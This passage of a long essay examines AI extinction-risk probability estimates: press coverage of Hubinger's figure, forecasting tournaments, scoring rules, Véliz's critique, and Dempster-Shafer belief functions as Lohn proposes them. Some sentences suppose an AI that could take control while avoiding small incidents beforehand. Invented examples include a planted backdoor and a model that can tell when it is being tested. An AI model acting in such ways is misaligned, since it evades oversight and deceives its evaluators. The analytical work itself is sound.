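The number is therefore Hubinger's, and his deadline is about September 2036. The Irish Times credited the estimate to a "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to 2030, apparently merging the two posts. Western Standard, in *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, changed the estimate to a 10% chance that researchers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, which is a claim about researchers' opinions. *‘AI could kill all humans’*, in Financial Express, correctly describes the estimate as Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low, and that he was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) emerging from AI systems that improve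 their successors.

If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4.5 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger fears systems that don't exist yet, so he would presumably put even less in the early years. His figure of ">10%" is also only a lower bound. Someone with a credence of 11% could have written it, and so could Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, Soares told an interviewer that he thinks it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have a decade left.

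Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will take it as an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford).

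### Missing reasons and the wrong kind of answer

People who object to these numbers may accept a single probability as an answer but think the forecaster has given no adequate reason for saying 10% rather than 1%. Or they may think a single probability is the wrong form of answer, and that an honest forecaster would give a range, some other measure, or no number.

Without a track record, a forecast of catastrophe may be poorly justified. To conclude that it also shouldn't be stated as a precise probability, a critic needs the further premise that a credence should be no more precise than the evidence behind it. Many Bayesians reject this premise. They hold that a credence summarises whatever evidence a person has, and that a person with poor evidence still has a credence.

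The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on existing estimates of extinction risk, because a state that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons, and these estimates don't provide any. They call their argument empirical and accept that better evidence could in theory change their conclusion. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They don't object to forecasting in general either, and in the preface to the October 2026 reissue of their essay, they note that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

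They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or subjective judgement.

Induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of which drivers to count as similar might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate the probability that anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

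They also say that AI differs from car insurance only in degree, since no reference class is ever uniquely correct. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, defended the use of reference classes for events that look unique. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for AI catastrophe but grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

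A Bayesian can average over several reference classes, but then has to choose the weights. Suppose one class suggests a risk of 0.01% and another suggests 5%. Equal weights give about 2.5%, and weights of nine to one in favour of the first give about 0.5%. The past cases do not determine the weights, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this method cannot justify one figure to someone who would weight the classes differently. It does let a sceptic dispute the choice of classes and weights, rather than just the final figure.

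Deduction needs a reliable model of how the event would come about. Astronomers have such a model for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's energy to the damage it does, so they can estimate how often a civilisation-ending impact occurs without having seen one. Models of AI have much weaker foundations. Several predict when AI will match people by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

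Forecasters can reply that they can set out their reasoning in steps without a complete theory. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would shift their estimates of AI risk. If a forecaster says in advance how much each answer would change her estimate, others can check whether she changes it by that much. This tests whether her reasoning is consistent, but her starting figure and her estimates of how informative each answer is may still be wrong.

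A forecaster who has neither a reference class nor a theory relies on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They examined the reasons tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. They add that combining many forecasts will not help if the forecasters share a bias. They suspect an upward bias, because people who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

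The evidence that the estimates are biased upward is weaker than the evidence that they are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but leave them aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for legislators, but it isn't evidence of which way the estimates err. A commenter on the essay raises a related problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. It is hard to see how evidence too thin to support other people's probabilities could support that one.

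In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more modest defence of collecting such numbers. He compares them to surveys of inflation expectations, which economists have tracked since the 1960s. A series of forecasts shows how opinions change and how people expect policies to work. This is a good reason to collect forecasts regularly, but not to rely on them.

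### What a score can show

Forecasters in other fields often can't explain their judgements either, and people trust them because of their record. Measuring that record requires a scoring rule, which assigns each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. For a single claim, the Brier score from the accuracy argument is (o − r)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't.

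A good scoring rule should encourage people to report what they think. Suppose a forecaster's credence in a claim is 0.1. If she reports r, her expected Brier penalty is

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r² = 0.09 + (r − 0.1)²

which is lowest when r = 0.1, as it must be for a strictly proper rule. If a tournament used the plain distance between r and o as the penalty, she would expect to lose 0.1 + 0.8r, and her best strategy would be to report 0. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It charges −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty for giving 0 to something that happens is infinite.

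Calibration is a simpler test. A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the claims she gives a 10% probability come true, about 20% of those she gives 20%, and so on. Someone who every day gives the average annual frequency of rain as the chance of rain will be calibrated but not very useful. The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules also reward a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones.

All of this needs many outcomes, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 will have only one, and it will do little to show which forecast was right. The sceptical group's figure is 0.1% and the concerned group's is 25%. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the concerned group 0.75, a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. Someone who in 2026 thinks that one of the two figures is right, and that each is equally likely to be, should by 2100 have a credence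 of only 57% in the sceptics' figure. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptics' favour would take eleven independent periods of the same kind without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 250 to 1, although nobody could use that evidence if humanity were extinct.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions could not substitute for a record on catastrophes, because ordinary scores hardly change when a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always reports the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but they calculate that showing this would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule and a trillion with the Brier rule.

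Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so that luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Scoring rules can therefore compare forecasters even on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and another gives each of them one in a million. If none of the events happens, the record favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1.

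The real obstacle is that nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about rare events therefore mostly restates their point about reference classes, and whether it holds depends on whether that earlier point does.

The tournament's organisers tried to get round the long wait by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which is called reciprocal scoring. In some other settings, this has produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. The method assumes that people get closer to the truth when they try harder, and that they have no better way to guess what others will say than to look for the truth themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds here. Evidence about extinction is so thin that extra effort may not help, and participants in the next tournament can start from the medians the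 institute has published.

### From smaller harms to extinction

AIRO instead addresses the lack of outcomes by having its AI systems forecast harms of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe whether the smaller harms occur, and Harford thinks those results might well tell us something about the larger risks. On a similar question from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel gives a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

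AI systems have become good enough at ordinary forecasting for this to be worth trying. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, in September 2026. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies accepts that the systems now forecast nearly as well as skilled people, but thinks such results are more like exhibition matches than rigorous comparisons. He also notes that the systems are sometimes overconfident.

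The forecasters' record may not extend to questions about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example from 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The result favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1, a larger ratio than the sceptics would gain from a century without catastrophe. But it is only one result, and AI capabilities tend to advance together, so several surprises about them may reflect a single mistake. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve could still be right about how dangerous it is.

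Forecasting a catastrophe would require extrapolating a long way, even from perfect forecasts of small harms. Suppose that AI causes ten incidents in a decade that each kill at least 1,000 people, and that the expected number of incidents killing at least x people is proportional to 1/x^a. This pattern fits many kinds of disaster reasonably well. A larger a means that incidents become rarer more quickly as they get larger.

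| a | Expected incidents killing at least 800 million people, per decade |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 90 |
| 1 | 1 in 80,000 |

Ten incidents would give only a rough estimate of *a*, yet the two values of *a* give answers that differ by a factor of about 900. Astronomers can make this kind of extrapolation because they have data on thousands of impacts and a physical theory that applies to both small and large asteroids.

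With AI, large disasters might not come from the same process as small ones. Most of the panel expected a major harm event to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Hubinger worried about superintelligence, and a system capable of taking control might avoid causing small incidents beforehand. Small disasters could also make large ones less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who accurately predicts smaller disasters has therefore shown skill at one part of the problem. To claim the same skill at predicting large ones, she needs an argument that they have the same causes.

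Coherence requires that the probabilities on the ladder not rise as the outcomes get worse. AI cannot be more likely to kill everyone than to kill a billion people, or more likely to kill a billion than to kill fifty. But if the least severe outcome has a probability of 62%, this only rules out estimates of extinction above 62%.

### Véliz's objection and the single number

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), a book on prediction, objects more broadly than Narayanan and Kapoor. The Irish Times quotes her saying that predictions about AI catastrophe "are all over the place because we are clueless", and that they therefore carry little information about the world. She cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, and the tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

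Those two figures concern different events with deadlines a century apart, so the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. The spread of estimates within the tournament supports Véliz better. Wide disagreement among informed people is a good reason to doubt any one of their estimates, but it doesn't show that all the estimates are equally bad. Véliz writes that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", which is a probability judgement about the question on which she thinks we are clueless.

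Véliz also argues that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". This sounds more like an objection to the form of the answer. If extinction depends on what people decide to do, perhaps it is a mistake to treat it like the weather. Some philosophers hold that a person can't sensibly assign a probability to her own action while she is still deciding whether to take it. That would apply to a company director deciding whether to train a dangerous model. But an outsider could still assign a probability to what the director will do, and the director could still ask how likely disaster would be if she went ahead. Véliz's argument is a good reason to ask for forecasts that are conditional on a stated choice, which are still probabilities.

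Her other worry is that people who panic over forecasts may become paralysed, or give power to those who promise safety. If she is right, forecasters should be careful about what they publish and how, but their credences could still be justified, and a probability could still be the right way to express them.

Among these critics, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to establishing the complaint about form, in a note to their essay. They say the theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecaster's belief is a single value, when it tends to be a wide range. For example, a forecaster might divide her credence equally among three models of AI risk, which put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Under a strictly proper rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value, 0.1%, might better capture what she believes.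 They also suggest that she should report the higher end of her range under the logarithmic rule, because it penalizes underestimates so severely.

They are wrong on the last point, because by their own account the rule rewards the average. The probability axioms also require the average. If she gives each model a third of her credence and accepts each model's figure on the assumption that the model is correct, her credence in catastrophe must be 3.4%. Nearly all of that comes from one alarming model, but this doesn't make 3.4% an overestimate of her credence.

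The range still shows that the forecaster's models disagree, which 3.4% alone does not. Another forecaster might get 3.4% from a single well-tested model. The two would publish the same number and accept the same bets on this one question, but new evidence against the alarming model could cut the first forecaster's estimate to about 0.06% and leave the second's unchanged.

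## Reporting ignorance separately with Belief and Plausibility

A forecaster with one well-tested model and a forecaster with three conflicting models can both publish 3.4%. The second forecaster could show readers the difference by using Dempster-Shafer theory to report her ignorance as a separate number. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes using the theory to assess AI risk.

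### The mass function

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. In ordinary probability, you would have to divide all your credence about the next roll between "star" and "blank". In Dempster-Shafer theory, you can also give weight to "star or blank" and leave it undivided. A mass function, m, assigns these weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. For the die:

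m(star) = 1/6, m(blank) = 2/6, m(star or blank) = 3/6

The last mass represents the three unseen faces. Belief in a claim A is the total mass on everything that entails A, and Plausibility is whatever remains after removing the Belief in its negation:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that entails A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. The gap of 1/2 is ignorance about the three faces you haven't seen. If you saw all six, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

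For this die, Belief and Plausibility are also the lowest and highest values the chance of a star could have. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, notes that Dempster first interpreted them as such bounds. Shafer dropped that interpretation and took Belief to measure the strength of the arguments for a claim.

The theory's standard example is an unreliable witness. In Lohn's version, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in his guilt is 0.8, and the other 0.2 is assigned to ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence. Lohn says the probability of guilt is higher than 80%, presumably because an unreliable witness can be right by luck.

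But the probability can also be much lower. Suppose that if Mrs. Peacock is unreliable, she names one of six suspects at random, and that before she spoke you gave Mustard's guilt a credence of 0.001 because he seemed to be abroad. By Bayes' theorem, her accusation should raise your credence only to about 0.024, because it is so unlikely to be true that it is mostly a reason to doubt her. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) explains that a belief function, unlike a Bayesian model, does not condition on the parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities, which in this case is whom the witness accused. A defender of the theory could lower the Belief in Mustard's guilt by adding his alibi as a second piece of evidence, but she would have to remember to do so.

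### Lohn's triplets

Lohn writes an expert's assessment as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. In the die example, where the event is a star rather than a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn applies this to the 25% forecast from the concerned group in the 2023 project. One reading is [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes someone who knows how the risk works, as people can know the odds of a lottery. Another is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes someone with hardly any evidence, most of it against catastrophe. A third is [0.25, 0, 0.75], which describes someone who says "probability" but means how much evidence there is for catastrophe. To tell these apart, he would ask forecasters how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe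 and how strong it is against one. Those questions are useful even to people who never use the rest of the theory.

Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by ignoring I and calculating C/(C + N). Another method splits the ignorance equally, giving C + I/2. Philippe Smets, who developed a later version of the theory, used this split to turn Beliefs into betting odds.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
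|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.5 |

Lohn's formula assumes that what you don't know resembles what you do know. This is reasonable for the six-sided die if you saw three of its faces at random. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it is like seeing four faces of a thousand-sided die, one of them a star, and concluding that the chance of a star is 25%. The formula also turns even the slightest evidence for catastrophe into a probability of 1 if there is no evidence against it.

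In a footnote, Lohn says that from a Bayesian perspective ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. This doesn't fit his formula, because someone who divides the 0.996 evenly should report about 0.5, not 0.25. The two readings of the 25% forecast therefore give the same probability under only one of the available conversions.

The choice of conversion also affects Lohn's suggestion that the sceptical and concerned groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. He gives the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. His formula converts these to 0.1% and 25%, which match the published figures. Splitting the ignorance equally instead gives about 25% and 50%. Under that conversion, anyone who reports 0.1% can have at most 0.002 of ignorance, so the sceptics could not have had 0.5. Lohn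 says only that equal Beliefs are mathematically possible, and thinks the reasons the groups gave suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

### Combining two experts

Lohn then considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean.

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one expert by each mass from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two have in common. For triplets this gives:

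C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

N = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂

I = I₁I₂

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

K is the conflict, where one expert's mass is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards K and divides C, N and I by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule adds K to the ignorance.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. There is no conflict, so both rules give the same Belief:

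0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32

The experts are like two unreliable witnesses who accuse the same man, and 0.32 is the probability that at least one of them is reliable. This is why Belief is no longer a lower bound on probability once people combine evidence. If one expert had said that the probability was at least 0.15 and the other at least 0.2, you could conclude only that it was at least 0.2.

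If both experts assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. The agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

The analyst can also discount the judgements of experts she doesn't fully trust. If she trusts each expert 30%, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which turns the second pair of triplets into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

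| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, with 30% reliability | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, with 30% reliability | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. The analyst sets three context-dependent parameters: how to divide the remainder, how far to discount each expert, and how to handle conflict. Lohn calls this variation in results an important shortcoming.

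She has also assumed that the experts' evidence is independent. Under that assumption, ten experts who each report [0.15, 0, 0.85] would give a combined Belief of 0.80. If all ten had read the same paper and nothing else, they would share a single piece of evidence, and the combined Belief should still be 0.15.

The figure of 0.042 depends on another assumption that is easier to miss. Lohn says that combining the experts by Bayes' theorem would give the same number, but this is true only if they both started from a credence of 50%. If their evidence is independent and they started from the same credence, the rule for the odds (the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe) is:

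combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / starting odds

| Shared starting credence in catastrophe | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 81% |

With no ignorance in the triplets, Dempster's rule treats every figure below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. For an event that most people initially consider unlikely, this could easily be the wrong way round. Two experts who report 15% and 20% have found evidence against catastrophe if they both started at 50%, but strong evidence for it if they both started at 1%.

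### Experts who contradict each other

Discarding conflict makes sense when the contradictory combination is impossible. Lohn adds a second witness, Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. Only one person committed the murder, so the witnesses can't both be reliable. The jury can discard that case, which had a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and rescale the rest. Belief in Mustard's guilt becomes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and belief in Plum's becomes 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. Pearl describes Dempster's rule in general as conditioning on the evidence not being contradictory. An analyst should do this only where she has reason to rule contradictions out.

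Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can lead to paradoxes, and refers readers to the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In the best-known example, one doctor examines a patient and assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, even though both think it very unlikely.

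A defender can point out that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the doctors' zeros are taken literally. If one doctor has ruled out concussion and the other meningitis, only the tumour is left. The mistake is treating fallible doctors as able to rule anything out. If an analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable, Belief in a tumour falls to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each. Without this adjustment, Yager's rule leaves almost all the mass on ignorance.

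This defence works, but a 10% discount changed the answer from 1 to 0.01, so anyone relying on such a calculation should try other discounts too. This form of the paradox doesn't arise with Lohn's triplets because they have only two outcomes. It could arise if experts divided catastrophe into misuse, loss of control and war, and each backed a different cause.

### Experts who have read the same evidence

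If two experts interpret the same articles differently, combining their judgements by either rule would count the articles twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for this case. The analyst gives the experts weights that add up to 1, raises each expert's masses to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. With equal weights, the analyst takes square roots. For the two discounted experts, √(0.045 × 0.06) is about 0.052, and the pooled triplet is [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Pooling an expert with an exact copy of herself leaves her triplet unchanged, as it should. The weights and the decision to treat the experts' evidence as shared also depend on context.

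Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian, which he explains as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. Averaging A with B and then the result with C gives A/4 + B/4 + C/2. Averaging A with C and B with C and then averaging the two results gives the same answer, although Lohn says the answers differ.

In the standard definition, a pooling method is externally Bayesian if, when everyone learns the same evidence and agrees on its likelihoods, the result is the same whether the experts update before the analyst pools or the analyst pools first and then updates. Suppose a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned expert who puts it at 25% both learn something that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not.

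| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 59% | 39% |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 15% | 15% |

Logarithmic pooling has this advantage when experts report probabilities, so Lohn's preference is defensible even though his explanation is wrong. The advantage doesn't carry over to triplets that contain ignorance, at least if people update them by Dempster's rule. Suppose one expert has [0.2, 0, 0.8] and another has [0, 0.2, 0.8]. Pooling gives [0, 0, 1], because a zero from either expert makes the pooled value zero. If they then update on evidence of [0.5, 0, 0.5], Belief in catastrophe is 0.50, whereas it is 0.55 if they each update before pooling.

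### Can a probability represent complete ignorance?

Norton argues for separating ignorance from disbelief using Shafer's question of how strongly we should believe that there are living beings in orbit around Sirius. A low probability of life means a high probability of no life, and we have no evidence for that either. Assigning 1/2 to each can't represent ignorance in general, because three mutually exclusive possibilities can't each have a probability of 1/2. This argument doesn't depend on any rule for combining experts' judgements.

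Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. He uses John Maynard Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain.

1. If you have no reason to favour one possibility over another, you should believe them equally.
2. If you are completely ignorant, this holds however you divide up the possibilities.
3. So France, Ireland and Great Britain must all get the same value, and so must France and "Ireland or Great Britain".
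4. Call that value I. If values add up, I = I + I, so I must be 0. But then the three countries together get 0, although the man certainly comes from one of them.

People usually reject the second step by saying that one way of dividing the possibilities is right. They might say, for example, that three countries are a more natural list than France and the British Isles. Norton replies with a case where neither description is more natural. A glass contains water and wine, and all you know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If you spread probability evenly over that range, there is a 2/3 probability that the glass contains more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a 2/3 probability of more wine than water.

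As Norton notes, this rules out only the even spread. A different distribution, with density proportional to 1 divided by the ratio, treats water and wine alike. To exclude every distribution, he considers a quantity x about which you know only that it is between 0 and 1. You know just as much if you replace x with 1 − x or with 1 − √(2x − x²). Both replacements stay between 0 and 1, and applying either one twice returns x. A distribution unchanged by the first must have half its probability below 0.5, and one unchanged by the second must have half below about 0.29. A distribution can meet both conditions only if it has no probability between about 0.29 and 0.5, and Norton extends the argument to show that it would have none anywhere.

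Norton concludes that a completely ignorant person should give the same non-numerical value to every claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. The triplet [0, 0, 1] comes close, because it gives each such claim Belief 0 and Plausibility 1 however you divide up the possibilities.

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, illustrates how using one number for both ignorance and disbelief hides the difference between them. Suppose you think that *The Tempest* could have any of 20,000 lengths, all equally plausible. You then give probability 1/20,000 to its having exactly 16,633 words. You might give a similar probability to Shakespeare having written the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a film from 1956. Learning that the second claim was true would astonish you, but learning that the first was true would not. Benétreau-Dupin thinks that a Bayesian can represent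 this difference with a set of probabilities, though someone who started with a set of every possible distribution would never learn anything. Someone who starts with a completely ignorant triplet can learn, perhaps too easily, because combining [0, 0, 1] with any expert's triplet by Dempster's rule just returns the expert's.

Norton's argument refutes the claim that a single probability distribution can express complete ignorance. It doesn't show that people should stop having credences about AI, because few forecasters are completely ignorant about it. Subjective Bayesians can also accept the conclusion, because they treat a prior as a personal starting point and not as what the evidence requires. Norton calls this perhaps the most satisfactory response, but points out that every prior then includes a judgement the evidence does not support.

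### Pearl's objections

Pearl gives Belief a clear meaning as the probability that the available evidence is enough to prove the claim, but he asks why anyone would want to know that. An engineer repairing a circuit usually wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation. If she used the second probability to choose which parts to test or replace, she might choose badly.

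The same is true of a regulator. A Belief in catastrophe of 0.001 may mean that nobody has looked, so it is no reason to relax. A Plausibility of 0.997 is no better as a reason to worry, because if you know nothing about a model, "it causes a catastrophe" and "it prevents one" both have a Plausibility of 1. Lohn suggests that high Plausibilities might motivate more aggressive policy, but he also wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities alongside the two new questions, and says that his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. This meets much of Pearl's complaint, but it means that the decision still depends on the probability.

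Pearl also shows that belief functions can't represent some common kinds of partial knowledge. To adapt one of his examples to AI safety, suppose you know that each of two safety monitors works half the time, but have no idea whether they tend to fail together. "Both work" could have any probability from 0 to 1/2, as could each of the other three combinations, so all four should have Belief 0. "The first monitor works" should have Belief 1/2. Since the individual combinations have no mass, a mass of 1/2 must be assigned to that claim itself. The same goes for "the first fails", "the second works" and "the second fails". These four masses would add up to 2, but the total mass must be 1.

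Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions can't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them. He was praising the theory as a way to record evidence, but doubted its use for almost everything after that.

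### A distribution over chances

Many Bayesians think that ordinary probability can already distinguish ignorance from randomness. A person can have credences about what the chance of an event is, as well as a credence in the event. The die with three unseen faces has four possible chances of a star. Here are the credences that follow from Carnap's rule with λ = 2, after seeing one star and two blanks:

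| Stars on the unseen faces | Chance of a star | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 29% |
| 1 | 2/6 | 34% |
| 2 | 3/6 | 26% |
| 3 | 4/6 | 11% |

The average chance is about 0.37, which is your credence in a star on the next roll. Someone who has inspected all the faces of a thirty-sided die and found eleven stars will have the same credence for that die. If a friend then rolls each die out of sight and reports that both landed on a star, your credence in a star on the next roll rises to about 0.44 for the half-seen die but stays at about 0.37 for the thirty-sided die. The possible chances for the half-seen die range from 1/6 to 4/6, matching Belief and Plausibility, but the distribution also gives the credibility of each value.

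Lohn is therefore right that a single probability hides ignorance, but wrong if he thinks this is a limitation of probability theory. He accepts that distributions improve on single numbers, but objects that they impose structure that is rarely justified. The table does depend on λ, and Norton's argument about quantities between 0 and 1 applies to an unknown chance if all you know is that it lies in that range. But you usually know more. For example, you know that a chance of 0.1 would produce a star about once in ten rolls, which gives you a reason to prefer some descriptions to others.

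The reply is weaker for AI catastrophe, where there are no faces to count. The forecaster with three models may suspect that none of them is right. A Bayesian can add "none of these" to the list, but then she needs a probability of catastrophe in that case, and she may have no idea what it should be. With a triplet, she can assign that part to ignorance without estimating this probability. If she later needs a single probability for a decision, she will face the same question when she chooses between converting the triplet with C/(C + N) and with C + I/2.

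Risk analysts can report ignorance more simply by giving a probability together with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) describes this practice and reports some consensus that it communicates risk better than pairing a probability with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. One of the two forecasters at 3.4% could then write "3.4%, strong knowledge" and the other "3.4%, weak knowledge". An analyst can't put those labels through a combination rule, but readers don't need that if they only want to know how far to trust the number.

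## Choosing a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim

A label such as "strong knowledge" covers everything behind a forecast. Assessors also call single findings strong or weak, and philosophers have proposed at least nine formulas for what that could mean. Suppose an evaluation of a new model produces three findings, with invented numbers:

- Odd outputs raise the assessor's credence that someone planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) from 0.001 to 0.03.
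- A change in the model's behaviour raises her credence that it can tell when people are testing it from 0.5 to 0.95.
- Server logs raise her credence that someone stole a copy of the model from 0.01 to 0.08.

Her report has to say which finding is the strongest evidence for its claim. The answer depends on the formula.

### Five measures
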